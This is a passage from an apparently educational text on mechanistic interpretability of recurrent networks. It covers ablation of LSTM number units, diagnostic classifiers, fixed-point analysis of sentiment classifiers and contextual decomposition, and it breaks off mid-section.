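Setting a unit to zero removes its information about number only if zero is neutral, and there is no general reason it should be. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore calls zero an arbitrary value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) says that zero also typically falls outside the range of values that occur in a network's normal operation, and that it is more principled to insert the value a component takes on another real input. An LSTM's hidden values lie between -1 and 1, so zero is not extreme. The more serious problem in an LSTM is that zero may itself represent singular or plural.

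Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula that makes this easy to check. They developed it for transformers, but it applies to any single unit. Let $a$ be the unit's value on a sentence, and $a'$ its value on a partner sentence that differs only in the property of interest, such as the number of the subject. If we replace $a$ with some value $v$, the strength of the remaining signal is

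$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the information, and setting $\lambda = -1$ gives the unit its value from the partner sentence.

Suppose the singular unit has the value -0.8 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is plausible because the unit's input gate opens only for singular subjects. In a singular sentence, setting the unit to zero gives $\lambda = -1$, so the output layer receives the value that normally follows a plural subject. In a plural sentence, it gives $\lambda = 1$ and changes nothing. Only a value of -0.4, halfway between the two, would remove the number information in both cases.

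This would explain why removing unit 988 lowers performance only on sentences with singular subjects. The unit may be just as informative about plural subjects, by staying near zero, but setting it to zero cannot show this. The drop from 87.2% to 54.2% may also overstate how much the network depends on the unit, because the ablation replaces the correct signal with a false one instead of only removing it.

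Evidence from a different method supports this reading. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied the same network on the same sentences without setting anything to zero. They started from an embedding halfway between the singular and plural forms of the subject and moved it gradually to the actual form. They used gradients to trace how this affected the difference between the two verbs' logits along every path through the gates and cells. The path that consistently carried the most influence runs through the candidate and cell of the first layer into the candidate of the second, and then along the second layer's cell state until the verb. Units 776 and 988 stood out among the 650 second-layer units on this path.

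Both units had a strong influence whether the subject was singular or plural, although the ablations had suggested a split by number. Lu and colleagues say one possible reason for the mismatch is that the ablations assume zero is neutral. They also tested the path by intervention, but froze gates and candidates at their average values instead of setting them to zero. When they kept only the candidates at the subject and froze all the other gates and candidates between subject and verb, the network still chose the right verb in 70% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase. When they froze only the subject's candidates, accuracy was 51%. Freezing the candidates at the intervening noun raised accuracy from 87% to 93%, so that noun's number lowers accuracy on balance.

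### Backups that a single ablation misses

The two studies report different results for short sentences, but both can be right. Lu and colleagues found that units 776 and 988 were the most influential even when the verb came directly after the subject, whereas in the ablation study, removing either unit did no noticeable harm in such sentences. Influence paths measure how much a unit contributes to the prediction in the intact network, while ablation tests whether the network needs that unit. In short sentences, the short-range units also encode the correct grammatical number and can make up for the loss.

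Researchers have studied this problem more closely in transformers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known case from GPT-2 small, in which the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that copy information between positions, contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary". Yet removing all three lowers the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with these backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

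Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component to any method that examines components one by one in the intact model. They therefore remove the known components first, then measure how much more each remaining component matters. This picked out the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. For the English LSTM, the equivalent would be to remove units 776 and 988 and search the other 1,298 units again.

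Researchers disagree about whether such backups are dormant. Ahmad and colleagues found that components that appear to compensate for an ablation were often already counteracting the ablated component. The ablation removes the signal they were counteracting, so their opposing effect disappears without any new mechanism switching on. On this view too, the effect of a single ablation mixes what the component did with how the rest of the network responds.

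### The same mechanism in other networks

Lakretz and colleagues replicated their key findings with other random seeds, but only in English. The best evidence that the mechanism is more general comes from *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), which examined an Italian LSTM from the same collection and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit stored number with the same gate pattern as in English.

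However, the Italian models relied less on any one unit. In the original Italian model, removing the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy in PS from 94% to 75%, and no single ablation brought any of the 20 models down to chance. Reaching chance took two ablations on average and never more than three. With further ablations, accuracy in PS fell to around 10%, because these models default to the singular. The researchers chose which units to remove by their individual effects, so a backup unit that was inactive while the main units were intact would have ranked low. Gender agreement between nouns and adjectives also depended on very few units.

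Twelve of the Italian models had one-sided units like those in English, which respond mainly to either singular or plural. In the other seven, a single two-sided unit stored singular and plural as values of opposite sign. Zero lies roughly halfway between these values, so ablating the unit removes the number information instead of reversing it. This may be one reason why some single ablations did less damage than in English, but it cannot explain smaller damage in the models with one-sided units.

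In transformers, grammatical ability seems to be less concentrated. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with up to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units, and setting them to average values gave the same pattern. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Gemma. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject with verb and determiner with noun, shared many units. In the LSTM, removing a single unit out of 1,300 lowered accuracy by 44 points, but the comparison is uneven because that figure comes from one especially hard type of sentence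 and Lakretz and colleagues picked the unit because removing it did so much damage.

### Two subjects at once

If so few units carry number over long distances, the model should make errors when a sentence requires it to track two numbers at once. The follow-up tested this on Italian sentences such as "the son that the girls near the father love avoids the farmer" (in translation). While the long-range units hold the singular of "son" for "avoids", the network cannot reliably store the plural of "girls", because the short-range units have switched to the number of "father" by the time it has to predict "love". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would get the outer verb right and the inner one wrong, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject.

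When the two subjects differed in number, the model did better than chance on the outer verb but worse than chance on the inner verb, where it usually chose the number of the outer subject. Without "near the father", the short-range units could help, and accuracy on the inner verb was above chance.

The model made almost no errors on the second verb in sentences where one dependency ends before the next begins. In "the son says that the girls near the father love", the main number unit returned to about zero after "says" and then stored the number of the second subject. A rule that copies the number of the first noun would fail here whenever the two subjects differ in number. These results therefore rule out that shortcut for the Italian network, which simple agreement sentences could not do.

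The researchers gave 61 Italian speakers the same kinds of sentences, one word every half second, and asked them to press a key when they noticed a mistake. Like the model, people made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. In the longest nested sentences, they were only slightly above chance on the inner verb (p = 0.028). Unlike the model, they did not do significantly worse when the inner dependency was long than when it was short. The measures differ, since people failed to notice a wrong verb they had read, while the model assigned too high a probability to a verb it had not yet read.

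A correct prediction supports the proposed mechanism, but other mechanisms can produce the same failure. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four GPT-2 models on English versions of these sentences. The models were almost perfect on the inner verb when its subject was next to it, but with three more words in between, they fell below chance in one condition, where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. Transformers have no cell state, so this failure alone cannot show that a network stores number in one or two units. GPT-2 is old, but the six newer models in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) also had trouble with deep nesting, although they were tested on comprehension instead of agreement.

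Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained small LSTMs on an artificial language with nested pairs of nouns and verbs. In one network, a single unit carried the grammatical numbers of three nested nouns at once. The number of the latest noun had a large effect on the unit's value, and the numbers of earlier nouns had smaller effects. Before each verb, the effect of its own subject's number became clear. Removing this unit reduced accuracy on the middle and outer verbs to near chance when their subjects were singular. No single ablation had that effect on the innermost verb, whose number several units stored redundantly.

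This way of storing several numbers had limits. With twelve filler words instead of two between successive nouns and verbs, the unit's value before the outer verb no longer clearly showed whether the first noun was singular or plural, and none of the networks truly generalised to deeper nesting than they had seen in training. Still, this method shows that having few long-range units does not by itself explain the Italian model's failure. The training text may also matter, since sentences with two long nested dependencies are rare in Wikipedia but were common in the artificial language.

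## Reading and tracking the whole hidden state over time

Methods that use the whole hidden state can find information that a network spreads over many units. A diagnostic classifier predicts a property from all the units together. Dynamical analysis treats the state as a point in a space with one dimension per unit and tracks how it moves from word to word. Much of this research uses simpler networks than language models, such as classifiers that read a whole review and output one label, or small networks trained on artificial sequences. Studying these simpler networks gives clearer results, but a language model makes a new prediction after every word and may work differently.

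### Two ways to do arithmetic

Suppose a network reads "(5 - ((2 - 3) + 7))" one symbol at a time and has to output the answer, -1. A recursive strategy works out each pair of brackets separately. Just after the 3, it holds -1, the value of "2 - 3", and has stored the 5 for later. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression. It subtracts 2 from 5, then adds the 3, because the minus sign before the brackets reverses the one inside, so at the same point it holds 6. Both strategies give the right answer, so we can distinguish them only by their intermediate values.

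In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used this difference to study a GRU with 15 hidden units. They first plotted the units, and two of them changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting. However, the output layer barely used one of the two, and the plots did not explain the calculation as a whole. The researchers therefore listed the value each strategy would hold after every symbol and trained a linear model to predict these values from the hidden state.

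On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, longer than any in the GRU's training data, the predicted and expected values had a correlation of 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another classifier predicted from the hidden state whether to add or subtract the next number, with 93% accuracy on expressions of this length.

The network does not follow the cumulative strategy exactly. A running total jumps at each number and stays constant in between, but the values read from the GRU changed a little at every symbol. The fit was also excellent for expressions nested to the left, such as "(((5 - 2) + 3) - 7)", and poor for those nested to the right, such as "(5 - (2 + (3 - 7)))". The two strategies have identical intermediate values when all the nesting is to the left, so a good fit there cannot show which one the network uses. Right-nested expressions should also be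 easy to handle with the cumulative strategy, since all their brackets close at the end and no earlier sign has to be recovered. The evidence for the cumulative strategy comes from expressions with mixed nesting, where the gap between 0.95 and 0.52 is large.

### Reading number at one word and testing at another

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied diagnostic classifiers to the shared English LSTM language model. They ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, and recorded the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates in both layers. They trained a classifier on each of these ten vectors to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. They then tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the model had assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form and on sentences where it had assigned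 a higher probability to the wrong one.

| Vector | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, hidden state | 74% | 57% |
| First layer, cell state | 76% | 58% |
| Second layer, hidden state | 90% | 62% |
| Second layer, cell state | 91% | 65% |

These figures are averages over all the words of a sentence, so they don't show how the encoding changes from word to word. To find out, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each position from the subject to the verb and tested each one at every other position. If a classifier trained at the second word after the subject also works at the fifth, the state encodes number the same way at both. Lakretz and colleagues later ran a similar test on this network, but trained only at the subject.

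When the model got the verb right, classifiers trained at any position between the subject and the verb worked well at all the positions in between. Those trained at the subject or at the verb transferred poorly to other positions. The LSTM therefore seems to encode number one way as it reads the subject and another way while it carries the number towards the verb.

When the model got the verb wrong, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before any misleading noun had appeared. It fell below chance after the intervening noun. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the state no longer contains the subject's number, but below-chance accuracy more likely means that the state now encodes the intervening noun's number, as the short-range number units do.

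The low accuracy at the subject suggests that many errors begin there. This is hard to reconcile with the observation by Lakretz and colleagues that the long-range units almost always favoured the correct verb even when the network chose the wrong one. However, the Wikipedia subjects are more varied than "the boy" and "the boys", and some may be harder to encode. The classifier also used all 650 units, not just the long-range ones.

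### Correcting the state in mid-sentence

The main objection to diagnostic classifiers is still that the network's own gates and output weights may not use the pattern a classifier detects. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found a sign of this in a network that, unlike a left-to-right language model, predicted the endings of Basque words from the text on both sides. Even when the network predicted the wrong ending, classifiers could largely recover the information needed for the right one from its state.

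The classifiers in the Basque study had two hidden layers, so they could have computed properties that the state does not hold in any usable form. Hupkes and colleagues used a linear model for this reason, and warned that more complex classifiers might infer features that the network never uses.

Giulianelli and colleagues answered the objection with an intervention. They paused the LSTM right after the subject and had their classifiers predict the number of the verb from the hidden and cell states. They compared the prediction with the correct label to obtain an error $E$, and moved each state slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

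$$h' = h - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

For a classifier based on logistic regression with weights $w$, this is the same as adding $0.5\,(y - p)\,w$ to the state, where $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and $p$ is the classifier's probability of plural. The state hardly changes when the classifier is confident and right, and changes most when it is confident and wrong. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

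Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the test sentences from Gulordava and colleagues, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the versions with random content words. In the sentence "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model at first gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The correction reversed this order, mainly by lowering the probability of "suggest", while the scores of the words in between barely changed. The effect lasted into later words, where classifiers also became more accurate, even on the gates, which the researchers did not change.

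The first gain is only three more correct answers out of 41, from 32 to 35. The second is firmer, with 18 more correct answers out of 369. The correction removed a third of the errors in the first set and a sixth in the second. It may have been too weak to fix the remaining errors, or those errors may have arisen after the subject.

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their classifiers found features that the LSTM actually uses. Their experiment does show that changing the state along a direction found by a classifier affects the verb several words later, which we could not have learned from the classifier's accuracy. But the researchers supplied the correct answer from outside. The network's response to this change does not prove that it normally depends on that direction, or that no other part of the state serves the same function. Showing dependence requires removing information instead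 of adding it. The ablations of units 776 and 988 did this in the same network, although setting a unit to zero has its own problems.

### Fixed points and the length of memory

A classifier requires the researcher to name a property in advance. Researchers can instead watch how the hidden state moves and look for regularities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that Jeffrey Elman did this in 1991. He recorded the hidden states of a simple recurrent network as it processed sentences and plotted their paths using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of points varies most.

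Later work borrows more from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Write the network's update as $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where for an LSTM the state includes the cell values. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the network maps to itself under a constant input, usually a vector of zeros:

$$h^* = F(h^*, 0)$$

Researchers find fixed points numerically by starting from states that the network reaches on real text and adjusting them to minimise the squared distance between $h$ and $F(h, 0)$. They usually accept points that move very slightly, since a state that takes thousands of steps to drift noticeably is effectively fixed over a text of a few hundred words.

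Close to a fixed point, a linear equation approximates the update. If $\Delta h_t$ is the distance of the state from $h^*$, then

$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t$$

The entry $J_{ij}$ of the matrix $J$ measures how strongly a small change in unit $j$ now affects unit $i$ at the next step. The entries of $J^{\text{inp}}$ measure the same effect for small changes in the input. For some directions, called eigenvectors, multiplying by $J$ only scales a displacement by a factor $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. After $k$ steps without input, such a displacement is $\lambda^k$ times its original size.

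The eigenvalue therefore gives the length of the network's memory in that direction. Its time constant is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln|\lambda||}$$

An eigenvalue of 0.95 gives a time constant of about 20 steps, after which roughly 36% of a displacement remains. At 0.5 the time constant is 1.4 steps, and at 0.999 it is about 1,000. If $|\lambda|$ is above 1, displacements grow and the fixed point is unstable in that direction. The same formula turns a forget gate into a timescale, but an eigenvalue also includes the effect of feedback through the hidden state, and it describes a direction in which many units may change together.

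### A line that stores a running count

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used this method on networks that classify each review as positive or negative and do not predict words. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network on three datasets.

Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the states of the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, although its activation traces looked very complicated. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve aligned with the output weights. The slowest direction at each point ran along the curve and had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens. The next two had time constants of around 100 tokens, and the rest were faster.

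Such a row of fixed points is a line attractor. If something pushes the state off the line, it soon returns, but it stays wherever it is along the line. The position can therefore store a number, in this case the balance of positive and negative words so far. "Amazing" moves the state towards one end, "horrible" moves it towards the other, and neutral words have little effect. The lasting effect of a word $x$ is approximately

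$$(\ell \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x)\, r$$

where $r$ is the direction along the line and $\ell$, the matching left eigenvector, measures how much of the word's immediate effect the network will retain. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. With a time constant of 1,000, about 84% of the first word's effect is left at the end of such a review. With a time constant of 100, only 17% would be left.

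The same mechanism appeared in nearly all the combinations of network and dataset, but this may be partly because the task is simple enough to solve well by counting words. On Yelp, a classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. On the IMDB film reviews, this kind of classifier beat every recurrent network in the study.

The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10%, but errors accumulated over a review, and a fully linearised version of the network classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The fixed points therefore describe the main mechanism but don't fully reproduce the network.

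### How "not" changes the next word

A network that only counts good and bad words would treat "not bad" as negative. Shuffling the words of each review lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4%, so word order contributes to its accuracy. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the mechanism behind this effect in the same kind of classifier.

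They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state sideways, off the line. This changes the effect of the next word, because $J^{\text{inp}}$, the matrix that determines that effect, depends on where the state is. For example, "good" moves the state towards the positive end if the state is on the line, but has a different effect just after "not". The effect of "not" wears off as the state drifts back to the line over five to ten words.

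To find such words without a list, the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J^{\text{inp}}$. Large changes came from "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". Less obvious examples were "poisoning" and the numbers "zero" and "two", which make sense in reviews that give star ratings. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where these words sent the state, with words like "not" on one side and words like "extremely" on the other. Displacements in the two directions had average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so after ten words even the slower effect drops to about a tenth of its initial size.

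They then tested whether the network needs these two directions by removing them from the state at every step. The network kept counting positive and negative words but lost the effects of context. This is stronger evidence than the correction experiment on the language model, because the test removes something the network had computed by itself. The analysis explains how the network combines "not" with "good", whereas contextual decomposition measures how much the combination contributes to the output.

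Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested the mechanism by building it into a much simpler model, a classifier that only adds up word scores. They let modifier words change the scores of the words after them, with an effect that decays, and gave extra weight to words at the beginning and end of a review, as the GRU does. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. These effects, which can be written as a short formula, therefore account for about 90% of the GRU's advantage over the simple classifier.

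### More classes need more dimensions

A line can store one number, which is enough for two classes. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers with more than two classes. With three news topics, the states and fixed points filled a triangle in a plane. Two dimensions are enough for three topics because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. A network with $N$ classes therefore needs to store only $N - 1$ numbers, and its fixed points form an $(N - 1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. On artificial data, this held for up to ten classes.

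Other tasks produced other shapes. For star ratings, a plane was enough even with five classes. Its two dimensions corresponded roughly to whether a word is positive or negative and how strong it is, so "okay" counts as evidence for a middling rating. Another task was to label a text separately for admiration and approval. The hidden states of a network trained on an artificial version of this task filled a square, because the two labels need independent counts. Simple word counts from the training data predicted the number of dimensions, although strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training) could reduce that number.

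Researchers still use this approach for classifiers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) builds on it to study networks that classify requests by what the user wants.

Its value for language models is less certain. Aitken and colleagues say that accumulating evidence cannot solve language modelling, though it may be one component. The unit that tracked sentiment in a language model trained on Amazon reviews may be such a component. Number agreement needs a different mechanism. After "the boy near the cars", a network that added up the number of every noun would count one singular and one plural, which gives no basis for choosing "greets" over "greet".

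Another difficulty is that the eigenvalues are computed with zero input. This suits reviews, where most words are neutral, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the average word embedding in their networks was close to zero. In the English language model, however, the gates of the number units depend on the incoming words. An eigenvalue computed without input might describe how long such a unit can hold a grammatical number, but not the effect of the word that clears it.

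### When fixed points explain little

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a mechanism that exists only while input is arriving. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the possible outputs. The researchers trained simple recurrent networks to turn random noise, their only input, into sequences with the same statistics as such a model's outputs. Like language models, these networks can generate sequences, but theirs are artificial and use just three symbols.

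Without input, every network settled into a single fixed point, although one would expect a separate fixed point for each hidden state. With noise, the network's state went round a closed loop. It lingered in slow regions, each associated with a particular output, and crossed quickly between them. Torre and colleagues report that linearising around the fixed point gave limited insight, because the loop disappears when the noise stops.

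They explained the switching by studying both the paths of the whole state and individual units, since neither alone would have given this account. In a network that imitated a two-state model, two groups of three units triggered the switches, one group for each direction. About 70 other units accumulated the noise and pushed these "kick neurons" towards their threshold. Silencing the kick neurons kept the state trapped in its current region, while doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one.

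### Information stored by size instead of direction

Linear classifiers rely on a network storing different pieces of information in different directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found networks that do not store information this way. They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Even the smallest networks reproduced at least 95% of the sequences without error.

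The largest networks worked as expected, with a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence. In the networks with 48 and 64 units, the researchers found no such directions. What they did notice was that all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state with less strength than the one before. A simplified version with a scaling factor of 0.4 shows how this can work. After the tokens A, B and C, the state is

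$$h = 1.0\,a + 0.4\,b + 0.16\,c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the directions for the three tokens. A has the largest share, so the network outputs A first. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts $a$ from the state, which leaves B with the largest share, and so on. With any factor below 0.5, all later tokens together add up to less than the current one, however long the sequence is. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

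The onion needs only 30 directions to store 30 tokens at nine positions, whereas a separate direction for each token at each position would require 270 in a state with 64 dimensions. Ordinary diagnostic classifiers mostly fail to decode it. In the 64-unit networks, a linear classifier recovered 1% of the sequences and a more flexible one with a hidden layer recovered 4%, while a classifier that removes one token at a time, as the network does, recovered 97%. Network size alone does not explain the low scores, because a linear classifier recovered 89% of the sequences from 64-unit GRUs that were trained without their own outputs as input and so could not remove tokens this way.

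Interventions supported the account. Replacing a token by subtracting its direction and adding another token's, scaled to suit the position, made the 64-unit networks produce the intended sequence 87% of the time. But the same intervention worked 94% of the time in the 1,024-unit networks, which, unlike the smaller ones, have separate directions for each position. A successful intervention can therefore fit more than one account of how a network stores information, and this also applies to the correction of grammatical number.

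Onion storage appeared only in small networks on an artificial task, and it suits information that the network needs back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can learn it too, but did not test them. In a language model, the output layer is linear, so information can affect the next word only through a weighted sum of the top layer's hidden values. Information for a later word need not be linearly readable yet, because it will first pass through more gates and candidates. If a linear classifier fails to recover the subject's number halfway between subject and verb, the network may have lost that information or stored it in a form that the classifier cannot decode.

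## How contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's state

Contextual decomposition (CD) calculates a word or phrase's share of a single prediction, which diagnostic classifiers, ablations and fixed points do not do. It does this during an ordinary run of the trained LSTM. CD was developed from a simpler method that gave every word its own share of the final cell state.

### Cell decomposition: one term per word

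Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, studied LSTMs that read a text and then classify it. The final hidden state is $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$, and a class with output weights $u$ has the logit $u \cdot h_T$. The easiest way to divide this logit among the words is to measure how much the cell changed at each one:

$$u \cdot h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} u \cdot \big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1}))\big)$$

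This is a telescoping sum. Every $\tanh(c_j)$ before the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final one is left.

The scores add up to the right total, but a word's score ignores what later happens to its content. Suppose the first word writes 1 into an empty cell, and the second word sets the forget gate to 0.1 and writes nothing. The cell ends at 0.1. The first word gets $\tanh(1) = 0.762$ and the second gets $\tanh(0.1) - \tanh(1) = -0.662$. Both words look important, although the cell is nearly empty. Murdoch and Szlam found many such false positives in practice.

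Their remedy, cell decomposition, writes out the cell equation over the whole text:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

Each term is what word $j$ wrote, multiplied by every later forget gate. In the example, $e_1$ is 0.1 and $e_2$ is 0. The terms still have to pass through tanh, so Murdoch and Szlam use a second telescoping sum, which adds the terms in the order of the words:

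$$u \cdot \big(o_T \odot [\tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_j) - \tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_{j-1})]\big)$$

To compare the two kinds of score, they collected phrases that consistently scored high and used them as rules in a classifier that only matches strings. On WikiMovies, a set of questions about films with answers in Wikipedia articles, the rules from cell decomposition answered 74.3% correctly and the rules from cell changes 69.4%. The LSTM itself reached 80.1%. Cell decomposition also did better on Yelp reviews (86.5% to 81.2%) but slightly worse on single sentences from film reviews (76.2% to 77.4%). This fits the explanation, because the network forgets less over a short text.

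Cell decomposition takes the gates and the candidate as given. In "not good", the candidate at "good" depends on a hidden state that already contains "not", yet the method credits everything added to the cell at that step to "good". Adding the words in a fixed order also distorts their scores. If two words contribute 1 and 2 to a cell, the earlier word gets 0.762 and the later one gets 0.233, although it contributed twice as much.

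### Following one phrase at a time

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, gave up the separate term for each word. They choose one phrase, the phrase in focus, and split both of the LSTM's states in two:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The inside part $\beta$ contains contributions that come from the phrase alone. The outside part $\gamma$ contains everything that involves something else, even partly. The effect of "not" on "good" belongs to $\gamma$ when the phrase is just "good", but to $\beta$ when the phrase is "not good". A phrase's score can therefore differ from the sum of its words' scores, which makes it possible to measure interactions such as negation.

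All the parts start at zero, and the method then goes through the text once. At each word, the embedding $x_t$ counts as inside if the word belongs to the phrase and as outside if it does not. The weight matrices cause no difficulty, since $V h_{t-1}$ is exactly $V\beta_{t-1} + V\gamma_{t-1}$. At a word of the phrase, the input to the forget gate therefore has three parts:

$$\underbrace{W_f x_t + V_f \beta_{t-1}}_{\text{inside}} \;+\; \underbrace{V_f \gamma_{t-1}}_{\text{outside}} \;+\; \underbrace{b_f}_{\text{intercept}}$$

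At words outside the phrase, $W_f x_t$ belongs to the outside input. The inside input remains after the phrase ends because $\beta_{t-1}$ still contains the phrase's contribution to the hidden state.

Contextual decomposition requires no choices about how to split the LSTM's state until it reaches the sigmoid and tanh functions and the products between gates and content.

### Dividing an activation function

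Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh and everything else contributes 2. The output is $\tanh(3) = 0.995$. The phrase alone would give 0.762 and the rest alone would give 0.964. These add up to 1.726, well above 0.995, because tanh flattens as its input grows.

We can add the inputs one after the other and credit each with the change it makes, but the result depends on the order. If the phrase comes first, it gets 0.762. If it comes second, the output is already at 0.964 and the phrase adds only 0.031. Murdoch and colleagues see no natural order here, so they average over all of them. With two inputs this gives

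$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

The phrase gets $(0.762 + 0.031)/2 = 0.396$ and the rest gets $(0.964 + 0.233)/2 = 0.599$. Together they make 0.995.

This is the Shapley value from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Each player receives the average amount they add to the payoff, taken over every order in which the players could join. Inputs that always contribute the same amount get equal shares, an input that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares always add up to the whole payoff. An activation function here has at most four inputs, so there are at most 24 orders to average.

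These properties hold for each activation function separately, not for the network as a whole. Computing the Shapley value of "boys" for the final prediction would require running the LSTM many times with different sets of words present and absent. CD instead makes many small divisions within a single run and chains them together. Murdoch and colleagues therefore describe their rule as an approximation to Shapley values.

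### One step through the forget gate

For example, a single unit's forget gate might receive 1 from the phrase, -2 from everything else and 1 from the intercept. These inputs add up to 0, so the gate is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The old cell value is 1, of which 0.8 is inside and 0.2 is outside.

Murdoch and colleagues report better results when the intercept always comes first, so it gets $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The other two inputs then join in both orders:

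$$\text{phrase: } \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(2) - \sigma(1)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(0) - \sigma(-1)] = 0.190$$

$$\text{outside: } \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(-1) - \sigma(1)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(0) - \sigma(2)] = -0.421$$

The three shares add up to 0.5. The next step multiplies them by the old cell. The phrase keeps its old content times its own share and the intercept's share, and every other product goes to the outside part:

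$$\text{inside: } (0.190 + 0.731) \times 0.8 = 0.737$$

$$\text{outside: } -0.421 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = -0.237$$

The inside and outside parts sum to 0.5, exactly what the cell retains. The gate halves everything in the cell, so only 0.4 of the phrase's 0.8 survives. The method still assigns 0.737 to the phrase, the inside part, because it adds back the 0.337 that the outside input removed by lowering the gate. It subtracts the same 0.337 from the outside part.

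Without the outside input, the gate would have been $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and the phrase would have kept 0.705, less than the 0.737 that the decomposition assigns it. The assigned value is higher because the decomposition averages the phrase's effect on the gate over two orders. The effect is 0.231 when the phrase is added after the outside input and 0.150 when it is added before.

The inside part can therefore persist after the network has erased the content. Suppose the outside input is -10, the phrase's input is 0 and the intercept is 1. The gate is then practically closed, which erases the phrase's 0.8, but CD still records 0.585 inside and -0.585 outside. These two numbers cancel out, yet later steps carry both forward.

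In the opposite case, which matters for number agreement, the intercept and the phrase's input are both 0 and the later words hold the gate open with an input of 5. The gate value is then 0.993, with 0.5 credited to the intercept and 0.493 to the outside input. After three such words, the cell still holds 0.78 of the subject's 0.8, but only 0.1 counts as inside. In "the boys near the car greet", if "near the car" keeps the gate open, this rule gives most of the credit for the preserved plural to the outside part instead of "boys". Jumelet and colleagues developed generalised contextual decomposition partly to change this.

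### Sorting the products

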